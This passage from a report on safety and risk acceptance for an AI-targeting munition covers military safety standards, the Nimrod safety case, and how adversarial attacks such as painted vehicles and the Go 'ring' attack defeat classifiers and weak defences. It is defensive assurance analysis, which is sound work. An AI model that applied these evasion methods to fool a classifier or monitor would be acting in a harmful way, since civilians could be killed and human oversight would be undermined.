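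The risk level also depends on the unit of exposure. The standard allows a programme to count mishaps per missile firing, per flight hour or over the life of one item, for example. With $a$ at 1%, the limit is 0.05% per encounter, which makes the risk Serious. If the munition passes 50 civilian vehicles on each flight, and the enemy alters them independently, the limit is about 2.5% per flight, which makes the risk High. In safety rules for its Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, the Air Force (2026) tells analysts that a hazard's probability has no meaning without a stated exposure period.

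Accidental attacks on civilian vehicles belong in a separate entry, because random trials can estimate their probability. The munition's 299 clean trials support a probability level of Occasional at best, so the risk of accidental attack is High too. Lowering it to Serious would take 2,995 clean trials, and lowering it to Medium would take about three million.

### Four ways to rate a hazard without a likelihood

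The programme could **assume that the attack occurs**, as the nuclear rules do for accidents. Setting $a$ to 100% gives a limit of 5%, so the risk is High and the component acquisition executive has to accept it. Almost every weapon with an image classifier would be rated High on this assumption. To bring the munition down to Serious, analysts would have to draw 2,995 random scenes without a valid target and prove for every one that no permitted change induces an attack. A weapon rated High can still be approved if a senior official accepts the risk, which seems a reasonable requirement for a weapon that an enemy could turn against civilians. The standard defines probability as the likelihood that a mishap will occur, so the programme would probably need approval for a tailored definition.

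The programme could instead **use a range** for $a$. If analysts think $a$ lies between 0.1% and 10%, the limit lies between 0.005% and 0.5%, and the risk is either Serious or High. The programme then needs a rule for choosing which official decides. The safest rule is to send the decision to the official who would accept the risk at the worst end of the range, which also removes the incentive to argue for a low $a$.

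The third option is to **treat the hazard as software risk**, for which the standard doesn't rely on probability alone. The Department of Defense reasons that engineers can't estimate how often a particular software function will fail in the way they can for hardware. They rate how much control the software has, and that rating, combined with severity, determines how thoroughly they must examine it. The standard calls this the level of rigor. For a Catastrophic hazard:

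| Software control category | What the software does | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts with no chance for anyone to step in safely | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts, but leaves time for independent safeguards to step in | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with several independent safeguards | The same, without the code analysis |
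| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over anything that affects safety | None |

The munition picks its own targets, so it belongs in category 1 or 2. If the programme skips any of the required work, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The manager then either pays for the work or seeks acceptance of a High risk. If the programme does the work and finds a defect, it can use an optional appendix to rate the risk by how many independent safeguards would still have to fail before the defect caused a death. The risk is High with no safeguards left, Serious with one, and Medium with two.

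This avoids guessing $a$, but it suits ordinary software better than a classifier. The classifier's behaviour comes mostly from its trained parameters, so reviewers could read every line of code without finding the pattern that makes a bus look like a carrier. Counting safeguards can also mislead when there is an enemy. An operator who confirms each target is a safeguard against random error, but a well-painted bus may fool both the operator and the classifier. Even without an enemy, the Arnold rules limit the credit analysts can take for human checks. The rules cite human error rates of 0.1% to 10%, and analysts who rely on human action as a main safeguard can't claim a probability level below Occasional. In the standard's matrix, that leaves a Catastrophic hazard at High risk.

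The Navy has sponsored work on the first of these problems. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes 14 level-of-rigor tasks for AI that Bruce Nagy wrote for the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity. The tasks cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing, and each includes questions for developers to answer about the AI function. The confidence that a programme needs determines which tasks it must do.

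The last option is to **pass the hazard to the security process** on the grounds that an enemy caused it. This works only if the official at the end of that process accepts this kind of risk.

The best of the four ways to choose the official is to assume that the attack happens, because the enemy, not the programme, controls $a$. The programme should still do the software work, which produces much of the evidence the official needs. A range for $a$ could accompany the decision.

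### No AI revision yet

The current standard has no guidance on AI. According to Green, the Air Force drafted a revision, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021, with a cover letter that called the existing guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking". The draft put AI into the software process, but its criticality matrix for AI was unfinished.

A joint working group then considered whether to revise MIL-STD-882E, cancel it or adopt a standard from outside government. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the group identified 31 outside candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation. It rejected that one partly because it didn't require anyone to approve a risk before exposing people to it. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that by October 2024 the group's technical team had found 62 gaps in the standard, but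 revision F still needed a recommendation and an approval.

MIL-STD-882E still seems to be the latest revision. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists Change 1, from September 2023, as the current version, and the Air Force's Arnold rules still cited it in May 2026. Change 1 added civilian harm to the standard. None of the amendments that Hales lists alters the severity categories or the risk matrix.

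### The cybersecurity chain

Before a military system can operate, an authorizing official has to decide that its cybersecurity risk is acceptable. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts that process to AI:

1. The system's owner and security staff judge how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.
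2. They choose security controls to match, and record any departures from the standard set in a security plan.
3. Assessors check the controls. Any cybersecurity risk that remains unmitigated goes on a list of problems to track and close.
4. The authorizing official weighs these results, the test results and the system's mission, and decides whether to authorise it.

The guide draws heavily on ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which includes evasion. Security staff will therefore know such attacks exist. But the guide explicitly sets no expectations for how well an AI system should perform, and refers readers to other documents for them. Each organisation also sets its own risk tolerance. An authorizing official could therefore follow the guide fully without deciding whether a 5% ceiling on induced engagements is tolerable.

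The underlying process is also changing. On September 24, 2025, the Department of War (2025) announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which replaces the Risk Management Framework, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. The department faulted the old framework for static checklists and "snapshot in time" assessments. The new one has five phases, from design to operations, and uses automated monitoring from deployment onwards to keep authorizations up to date. *DoWI 8430.01* (2026), a Department of War instruction issued a year later, has a section on evidence for continuous monitoring.

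Continuous monitoring should help detect the theft of a classifier, because a theft from the contractor's network may leave traces. It is less likely to catch a painted bus. The camera works, the files are intact and nobody has broken in, so an intrusion-detection dashboard would show nothing wrong.

### How deception falls between the two

A safety engineer could reasonably treat the painted bus as a security matter, because MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as involving "unintentional" death, injury or damage, and the enemy meant the passengers to die. A security engineer could also reasonably call it a performance matter, because the software received an accurate picture of a bus and misclassified it. Operational testers would measure how often this happens, but they don't accept risk. Everyone could therefore do their own job without anyone formally accepting the 5% risk.

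The better reading puts the hazard in the safety chain. The army that launched the munition didn't intend to kill the passengers, and Change 1 defines civilian harm to include civilian deaths that result from military operations, with no exception for enemy deception. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) points out that Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs to include system safety, protection against tampering and cybersecurity. Green lists adversarial deception among the causes of AI safety problems after deployment. But none of these sources specifies who must sign to accept the risk.

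Induced aborts fit the safety chain even less well. If the enemy hides a tank from the munition and the tank later kills soldiers, the enemy's gun caused the deaths, so analysts would probably record a performance shortfall rather than a safety hazard. The official who decides whether to field the munition would then have to accept the 80% ceiling on aborts.

The Army's Aviation and Missile Command has tried system-theoretic process analysis, which covers both errors in one analysis (Mutuel, 2024, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*). Analysts start with what people could lose, then ask when it would be dangerous for a controller to give each command, fail to give it, give it at the wrong time, or let it run too long or stop too soon. For the munition, diving is dangerous if the vehicle is a bus, and failing to dive is dangerous if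 it is a tank approaching friendly troops. Without needing a probability, analysts then look for possible causes, which can include a software fault, poor training, or an enemy who uses paint to fool the munition.

With this method, safety, cybersecurity and software specialists can work on the same analysis at the same time. When the office applied it to the Army's future helicopters and the drones they launch, the team found missing interfaces and produced test cases that covered several disciplines. Mutuel also reports that the office had begun updating its software safety regulation for AI, and doesn't present the method as a complete solution. Analysts can use it to show that a painted bus is a hazard, but someone still has to assign an official to accept the risk.

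For the munition, the component acquisition executive should accept the risk of induced engagement, with the users' agreement. The authorizing official should separately confirm the security assumptions behind the attacker bound, for example that nobody has stolen the trained parameters. If those assumptions fail, the acquisition executive needs to know, because the 5% ceiling may no longer hold.

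### Britain's duty holders

In British military aviation, commanders decide whether to accept the remaining risk. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. An official review in 2009 found serious failures in the aircraft's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence then made named commanders, called duty holders, personally accountable for risk to life. They range from the commander of an air station to the head of a service. Each must be satisfied that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. If it isn't, they must refer it upwards or stop the activity.

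In the American system, an acquisition official signs for the risk and the users agree. The British arrangement has an advantage against an enemy who adapts, because a commander will probably hear about strange paint schemes before an acquisition office does and can stop using the weapon the same day. But a commander in battle is under pressure to keep using it, and may have no staff who can judge whether a robustness certificate still applies. A munition programme could have the acquisition executive accept the risk and give the commander the power to suspend use.

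### What the acceptance record should hold

MIL-STD-882E already requires the government to keep the weapon's configuration and the documents behind each risk acceptance for the life of the system. If new data show that a hazard is worse than the accepting official believed, someone has to accept the revised risk. The standard doesn't require an acceptance to include an attacker bound or an expiry date.

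Where testers can't produce evidence, Richard and colleagues recommend managing the remaining uncertainty by setting when an approval expires and who is responsible for it. They argue that some evidence can come only from a system in service, so fielding becomes a continuing decision. They are concerned with AI agents that accumulate memory and so drift away from the version that testers examined. The munition's classifier stays the same, but the evidence for it also becomes outdated because the enemy keeps learning.

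A record for the painted-bus hazard might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Enemy deception makes the munition attack a civilian vehicle |
| Version | Classifier 3, with its firing threshold |
| Attacker bound | Outside observer with 20 trials in 30 days, covering up to half of a vehicle's surface |
| Ceiling | 5% of scenes without a valid target, with 95% statistical confidence |
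| Known successful attacks | One pattern that worked on 3 of 100 trucks, and the effort needed to reuse it |
| Not covered | An enemy with a captured munition |
| Limits on use | No automatic attacks near towns or on roads open to civilians |
| Owner | The acquisition executive accepts the risk; a named officer on the programme watches for changes |
| Expiry | Four months after signature |
| Events that reopen it | Capture of a munition, theft of the parameters, a suspicious cover in footage, a strike on a civilian vehicle, or any retraining |

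The list of known attacks is important because a commander can't tell from a ceiling alone what to look for. The record would need to be classified.

Analysts can calculate an expiry date from how quickly the bound is likely to fail. If the bound fails once the enemy captures a working munition, and analysts put the chance of capture at 5% each month, the chance that the bound still holds after $t$ months is $0.95^t$. That is 81% after four months and 54% after a year. An official who wants at least an 80% chance that the bound holds throughout the approval should set the expiry at four months. The Arnold rules require a review of High risks every year and after any modification. Annual reviews may be frequent enough for a wind tunnel, but probably not for a weapon that regularly crashes on enemy territory.

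An expiry date also covers events that nobody notices. The US may not learn that the enemy has captured a munition, so if the record were reopened only after a reported capture, it could stay in force long after the bound stopped holding.

Reports from the field would help with the events that people do notice. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a proposal that would let military staff and contractors report AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incidents would include unintended harm that an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause, and vulnerabilities would include exploitable weaknesses that create safety risks. A new paint pattern that fools the classifier in a laboratory would probably qualify as a vulnerability, so the programme could reconsider its acceptance decision before anyone died.

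The official should also decide in advance what happens when the approval expires. A good default is to let the munition stay in use but require an operator to confirm every target until the official renews the approval. The operator may fail to notice some painted buses, and the radio link will sometimes drop, but troops who depend on the munition won't suddenly lose it. This is better than having to choose between grounding the munition and extending the approval, because a commander who needs it that week will press for an extension, and the official may grant one without new evidence.

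## How do these arguments fail?

An official can sign a complete acceptance record for the munition and still be wrong about the weapon. In most of the documented failures, people had real test results but drew the wrong conclusion from them, explained them away or never read them.

### Mistaking good average results for protection

A low natural failure rate, $p_N$, does not guarantee a low failure rate under attack, $p_A$, as the board game Go shows. The best Go programs play far better than any human in ordinary games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an "adversary", a program trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateur players can beat the adversary. It plays so that KataGo builds a ring of stones,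 and KataGo doesn't respond to the threat to the ring until it is too late.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. Each largely stopped the adversaries it had already faced, but lost to newly trained ones:

| Defence | Games won by old adversaries | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the ring attack | 0% | 92% |
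| Nine rounds of training against newer and newer adversaries | A few percent | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. The win rate of the adversary that had won 81% of its games fell to 4% when the program searched eight times as much before each move, although a different adversary still won 42% of its games when the program searched far more than that. But training the first adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

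These adversaries could run the Go program's network on any position as often as they liked, much as an enemy could with a captured munition. An outside observer with 20 trials couldn't have trained them. But human experts learned to carry out the ring attack by hand, and the attack also worked on Go programs that the adversary hadn't trained against. An enemy with little access might therefore copy an attack that someone else developed.

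An assessor can look for this mistake by checking the case's evidence for the bounded-attacker claim. An accuracy figure or a good combat record doesn't support it. A list of old attacks that no longer work doesn't either, since Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack. The best remedy is to have people who didn't build the defence develop new attacks against every version, and to record how much effort they needed.

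### Testing with weak attacks

A programme can run new attacks and still learn little if the attacks are poorly suited to the classifier. Most attack software calculates how the classifier's loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then uses these rates of change, called the gradient, to choose how to alter the picture. If the munition's designers round every brightness value to one of eight levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect. The gradient is then zero, so the software can't find damaging changes even though they still exist.

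*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this kind of effect. Attacks tailored to each defence defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. PixelDefend, for example, used a second model to clean up each picture before classification. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, but the tailored attack cut that to 9%.

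The same thing had happened before and has happened since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers evaded all ten detection methods they examined in one early study, and later broke all 13 defences they tried from 2018 to 2020. The mistake has now recurred in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026) covers attacks that reconstruct private training pictures from a model. Simple changes to the attacks let them recover substantially more information despite most of the defences tested.

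One easily checked warning sign is that outsiders succeed more often than attackers with full access to the classifier. A full-access team can do everything an outsider can, so a competent one should succeed at least as often. If it doesn't, it probably had trouble with its search. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls this pattern a strong indication of obfuscated gradients, but its absence doesn't prove that the attacks were strong. Researchers often treat a list of five such signs as a sufficient test, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that the list misses some cases.

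Standard attack sets are a sensible minimum. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), many models that had seemed reliable scored much lower once researchers tested them with AutoAttack. The programme should then pay a team to read the classifier's design and build an attack for it. In the rounding example, the team could search for an attack pattern using a smooth approximation of the rounding step, then try that pattern on the real classifier.

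### Explaining away bad results

Strong attacks are useful only if the programme accepts the results. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reported that from 2012 to 2017 testers found mission-critical weaknesses in nearly every major weapon programme that underwent operational testing. In one test, a two-person team gained access to a weapon system in an hour and full control in a day. Another team made its own message appear on the operators' screens.

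Some programmes already knew about the weaknesses. One had fixed only 1 of the 20 that an earlier assessment had found, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Officials blamed contractor error. Others questioned the tests because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Some said their systems were secure but could point only to a list of security controls, not to test results. *DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity*, a presentation by Chitikila (2019), listed "discounting results" and "pointing to controls" among the challenges the department had to overcome.

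The officials' complaint about access is sometimes right, because a successful attack with full access doesn't refute a claim that covers only an outside observer. But testers and the National Security Agency made the good point that extra access partly made up for the lack of time. Most assessments lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, whereas an enemy could spend months or years on the same system.

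Discounting can also distort a failure rate without anyone falsifying data. Suppose a red team defeats the munition's classifier in 50 of 100 scenes, which is strong evidence against the 40% ceiling. Officials then remove 20 of the successful attacks as unrealistic, leaving 30 successes in 80 scenes, or 37.5%. If they had applied the same standard to the 50 failed attacks and removed 20 of those too, the rate would have stayed at 50%, or 30 in 60.

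An assessor should ask whether anyone raised the objection before seeing the results, and whether the same weaknesses keep reappearing. The programme can prevent most of these disputes by setting the limits on the attacker and the rules for excluding trials in advance. For each weakness, it should either repair it and have the original testers try to defeat the repair, or get a named official to accept the risk.

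Progress since 2018 has been uneven. By then, the department had already issued or updated at least 15 policies on weapon cybersecurity. In a 2021 follow-up, the auditors examined five programmes and found that the contracts for three had no cybersecurity requirements when the department awarded them.

### Treating the case as paperwork

The safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft recorded the hazard that probably caused the 2006 fire, a hot-air duct close to places where fuel could collect, but nobody dealt with it. In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Charles Haddon-Cave, the senior lawyer who led the official review, reports that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The duct hazard was in both categories. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work.

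The Ministry of Defence's project team didn't read the reports carefully. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved them without reading any of them. The project team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, which made the safety case seem a formality.

Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety" in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew its safety case existed. Military safety cases in general were long and obscure and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and their audits checked the process rather than the content.

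An assessor could check whether people still use the munition's assurance case by asking those who signed it to name its weakest piece of evidence, and asking operators which situations they should avoid according to the case. Good answers would suggest that they do. The assessor should also count the unresolved entries and check that someone is responsible for each.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", making them much shorter, and having the services write them with a major role for front-line crews. The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*) and agreed to create an independent airworthiness authority. A munition programme needs a similar independent body, because people who write their own case may overlook the weapon's faults even if they understand it well.

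### Building both claims on the same mistake

The natural and attack results can look like separate evidence even when one bad simulator or set of labels has spoiled both. Suppose the contractor's staff mislabel a local type of civilian lorry, which appears in 2% of scenes, as a military truck. The classifier learns the same mistake from their labels, and the testers mark its answers as correct. In the attack trials, a cover that makes the classifier recognise the lorry as civilian counts as a successful attack.

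The Go programs are a documented example of a hidden shared cause. Different teams built several of them, but the ring attack worked on them all, so agreement between two programs would have been poor evidence that either was right. Researchers suspected the type of neural network the programs shared, but the attack also worked on a strong program that Tseng and colleagues built with a different type. They now think the likely cause is that all the programs learned by playing against themselves.

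A second simulator may be no better than the first if its developers used the same vehicle models and terrain. Some cyber tests in GAO's report used simulated connections to other systems because testers couldn't use the real ones. If both of the munition's claims relied on such a simulation, an error in it could affect both.

The assessor should trace each result back to its data, labels and software, and look for anything both claims depend on. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that sideclaims, such as the independence of two tests or the accuracy of a model, are often the main source of remaining doubt. The programme can then check the shared item against the real world. If people who know the local vehicles relabel 149 random scenes, they have a 95% chance of seeing the lorry at least once. A few trials with real covers would test whether the simulator renders paint and fabric correctly.

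### Relying on evidence after something changes

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which AI agents put under strain. A fixed classifier meets several of them more easily, but each could still fail for the munition:

| What testers assume | How it could fail for the munition |
|---|---|
| They can divide the relevant behaviour into classes and sample them | Developers let the munition choose its own search route |
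| They know what inputs the system will receive | The enemy invents a new covering |
| They know what equipment the system will connect to | A unit adds a data link from another drone |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | The tracker carries an error from one frame to the next |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The enemy secretly captures a munition |
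| The objective stays the same | New rules of engagement protect vehicles that used to be valid targets |
| A component's behaviour in testing is a reliable guide to its behaviour in the full system | A new autopilot flies lower, so the classifier sees vehicles from the side |
| An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | One operator has to supervise 20 munitions |

The assumption about declared changes is especially dangerous because programmes usually retest when someone changes the software. If only the enemy has changed, the configuration records stay the same.

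Even a declared change can seem too small to justify new tests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that one new language model resisted manipulation better than its predecessor, but a minor update then made it easier to manipulate than the predecessor. The Nimrod's use also changed. Engineers fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment about 20 years after the aircraft entered service, and the military flew it more heavily from the late 1990s. The most likely source of the fatal fire was fuel that overflowed during refuelling.

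An assessor can spot outdated evidence by comparing the dates of the tests with the dates of changes to the software, the threat report and the stated use. Richard and colleagues recommend narrower claims, monitoring in service and the expiry conditions described earlier. But monitoring works only if someone acts on the results. In one test that GAO reviewed, a warning system correctly detected the intruders, but operators ignored it because it was always red. Operators would probably also ignore a munition that reported a suspicious cover on every flight.

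### Leaving a threat out of both claims

Both claims can be true while the weapon fails for a reason that neither covers. Suppose a supplier unknowingly fits a counterfeit image processor that corrupts the picture when it receives a certain radio signal, which the enemy could send to make the classifier fail. Random trials wouldn't include the signal, and the attacker bound covers only changes to the scene outside the munition.

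The cyber tests that GAO reviewed had gaps of this kind. They didn't cover counterfeit parts and generally didn't target special components such as industrial control systems. One weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which the testers weren't allowed to attack. Such limits can have good legal or practical reasons, but a real enemy wouldn't have to respect them.

An assessor can ask the statisticians and the attack analysts for separate lists of what they left out. Anything on both lists is a gap, and an assurance case without these lists deserves suspicion. This check won't find threats that neither team thought of, so a third group could look for them using system-theoretic process analysis, which starts from the possible losses. Each gap needs a test, a limit on use or a named official who accepts it.

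### Reviewing the munition's case

Suppose an independent reviewer receives the file for classifier 4, a hardened version of the munition's classifier. The file claims a natural failure rate below 1% and a 40% ceiling under attack. It supports the ceiling by arguing that the red team searched thoroughly. The reviewer finds four faults:

| What the file contains | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|
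| 299 clean trials | The trials used classifier 3, before hardening |
| Labels from the contractor for both sets of tests | Independent experts relabel the 299 scenes and find six civilian lorries that the contractor and classifier 3 both called military |
| Successful attacks in 12 of 100 scenes with full access, and in 31 of the same 100 without it | The full-access team's search had stalled because the classifier rounds brightness values; an adapted attack succeeds in 55 scenes |
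| Separate lists of exclusions from the two test teams | Both lists include counterfeit parts, and nobody has accepted that risk |

The natural-conditions claim now has no direct evidence for classifier 4. Even classifier 3 failed six times in 299 trials, which supports an upper limit of about 3.9%. The ceiling is also doubtful, because if attacks could succeed in at most 40% of scenes, the chance of 55 or more successes in 100 would be only about 0.2%.

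The programme should correct the labels first, because it needs them for training and for scoring both sets of tests. If it reran the 299 trials before then, it would have to repeat them. It may also have to rescore the 55 successes. Developers can then retrain the classifier and freeze a new version. Testers then run fresh natural and attack tests on that version. Meanwhile, someone can inspect the image processors.

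### Is a flawed case better than none?

Defenders of assurance cases argue that reviewers can learn more from an explicit argument, even a flawed one, than from an unstated judgement. The munition review supports this view. If the file had recorded only that experienced testers were satisfied, the reviewer couldn't have compared version numbers, attack results or lists of exclusions. The wrong labels were harder to find because someone had to look at the vehicles again, but the file showed that both claims depended on those labels.

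The Nimrod is a harder test of this argument. Its safety case recorded the fatal hazard as unresolved, so a careful reader could have found it, and the review could later establish who had missed it. But the safety case also gave people false confidence. Officials who have a signed report may not ask for an analysis that they would have requested if they had known nobody had done one. Informal judgement hadn't protected the crew either, since the aircraft's design flaws had gone uncorrected for decades before anyone wrote a safety case.

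The defence is therefore right only when someone competent reads the argument and has the power to reject it. Haddon-Cave reached a similar view. He criticised the Nimrod's safety case but still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. A munition programme could test its reviewers by planting a few serious errors in a draft, such as a wrong version number or a missing test. If the reviewers approve the draft without finding them, their approval of the real case is weak evidence that it is sound.
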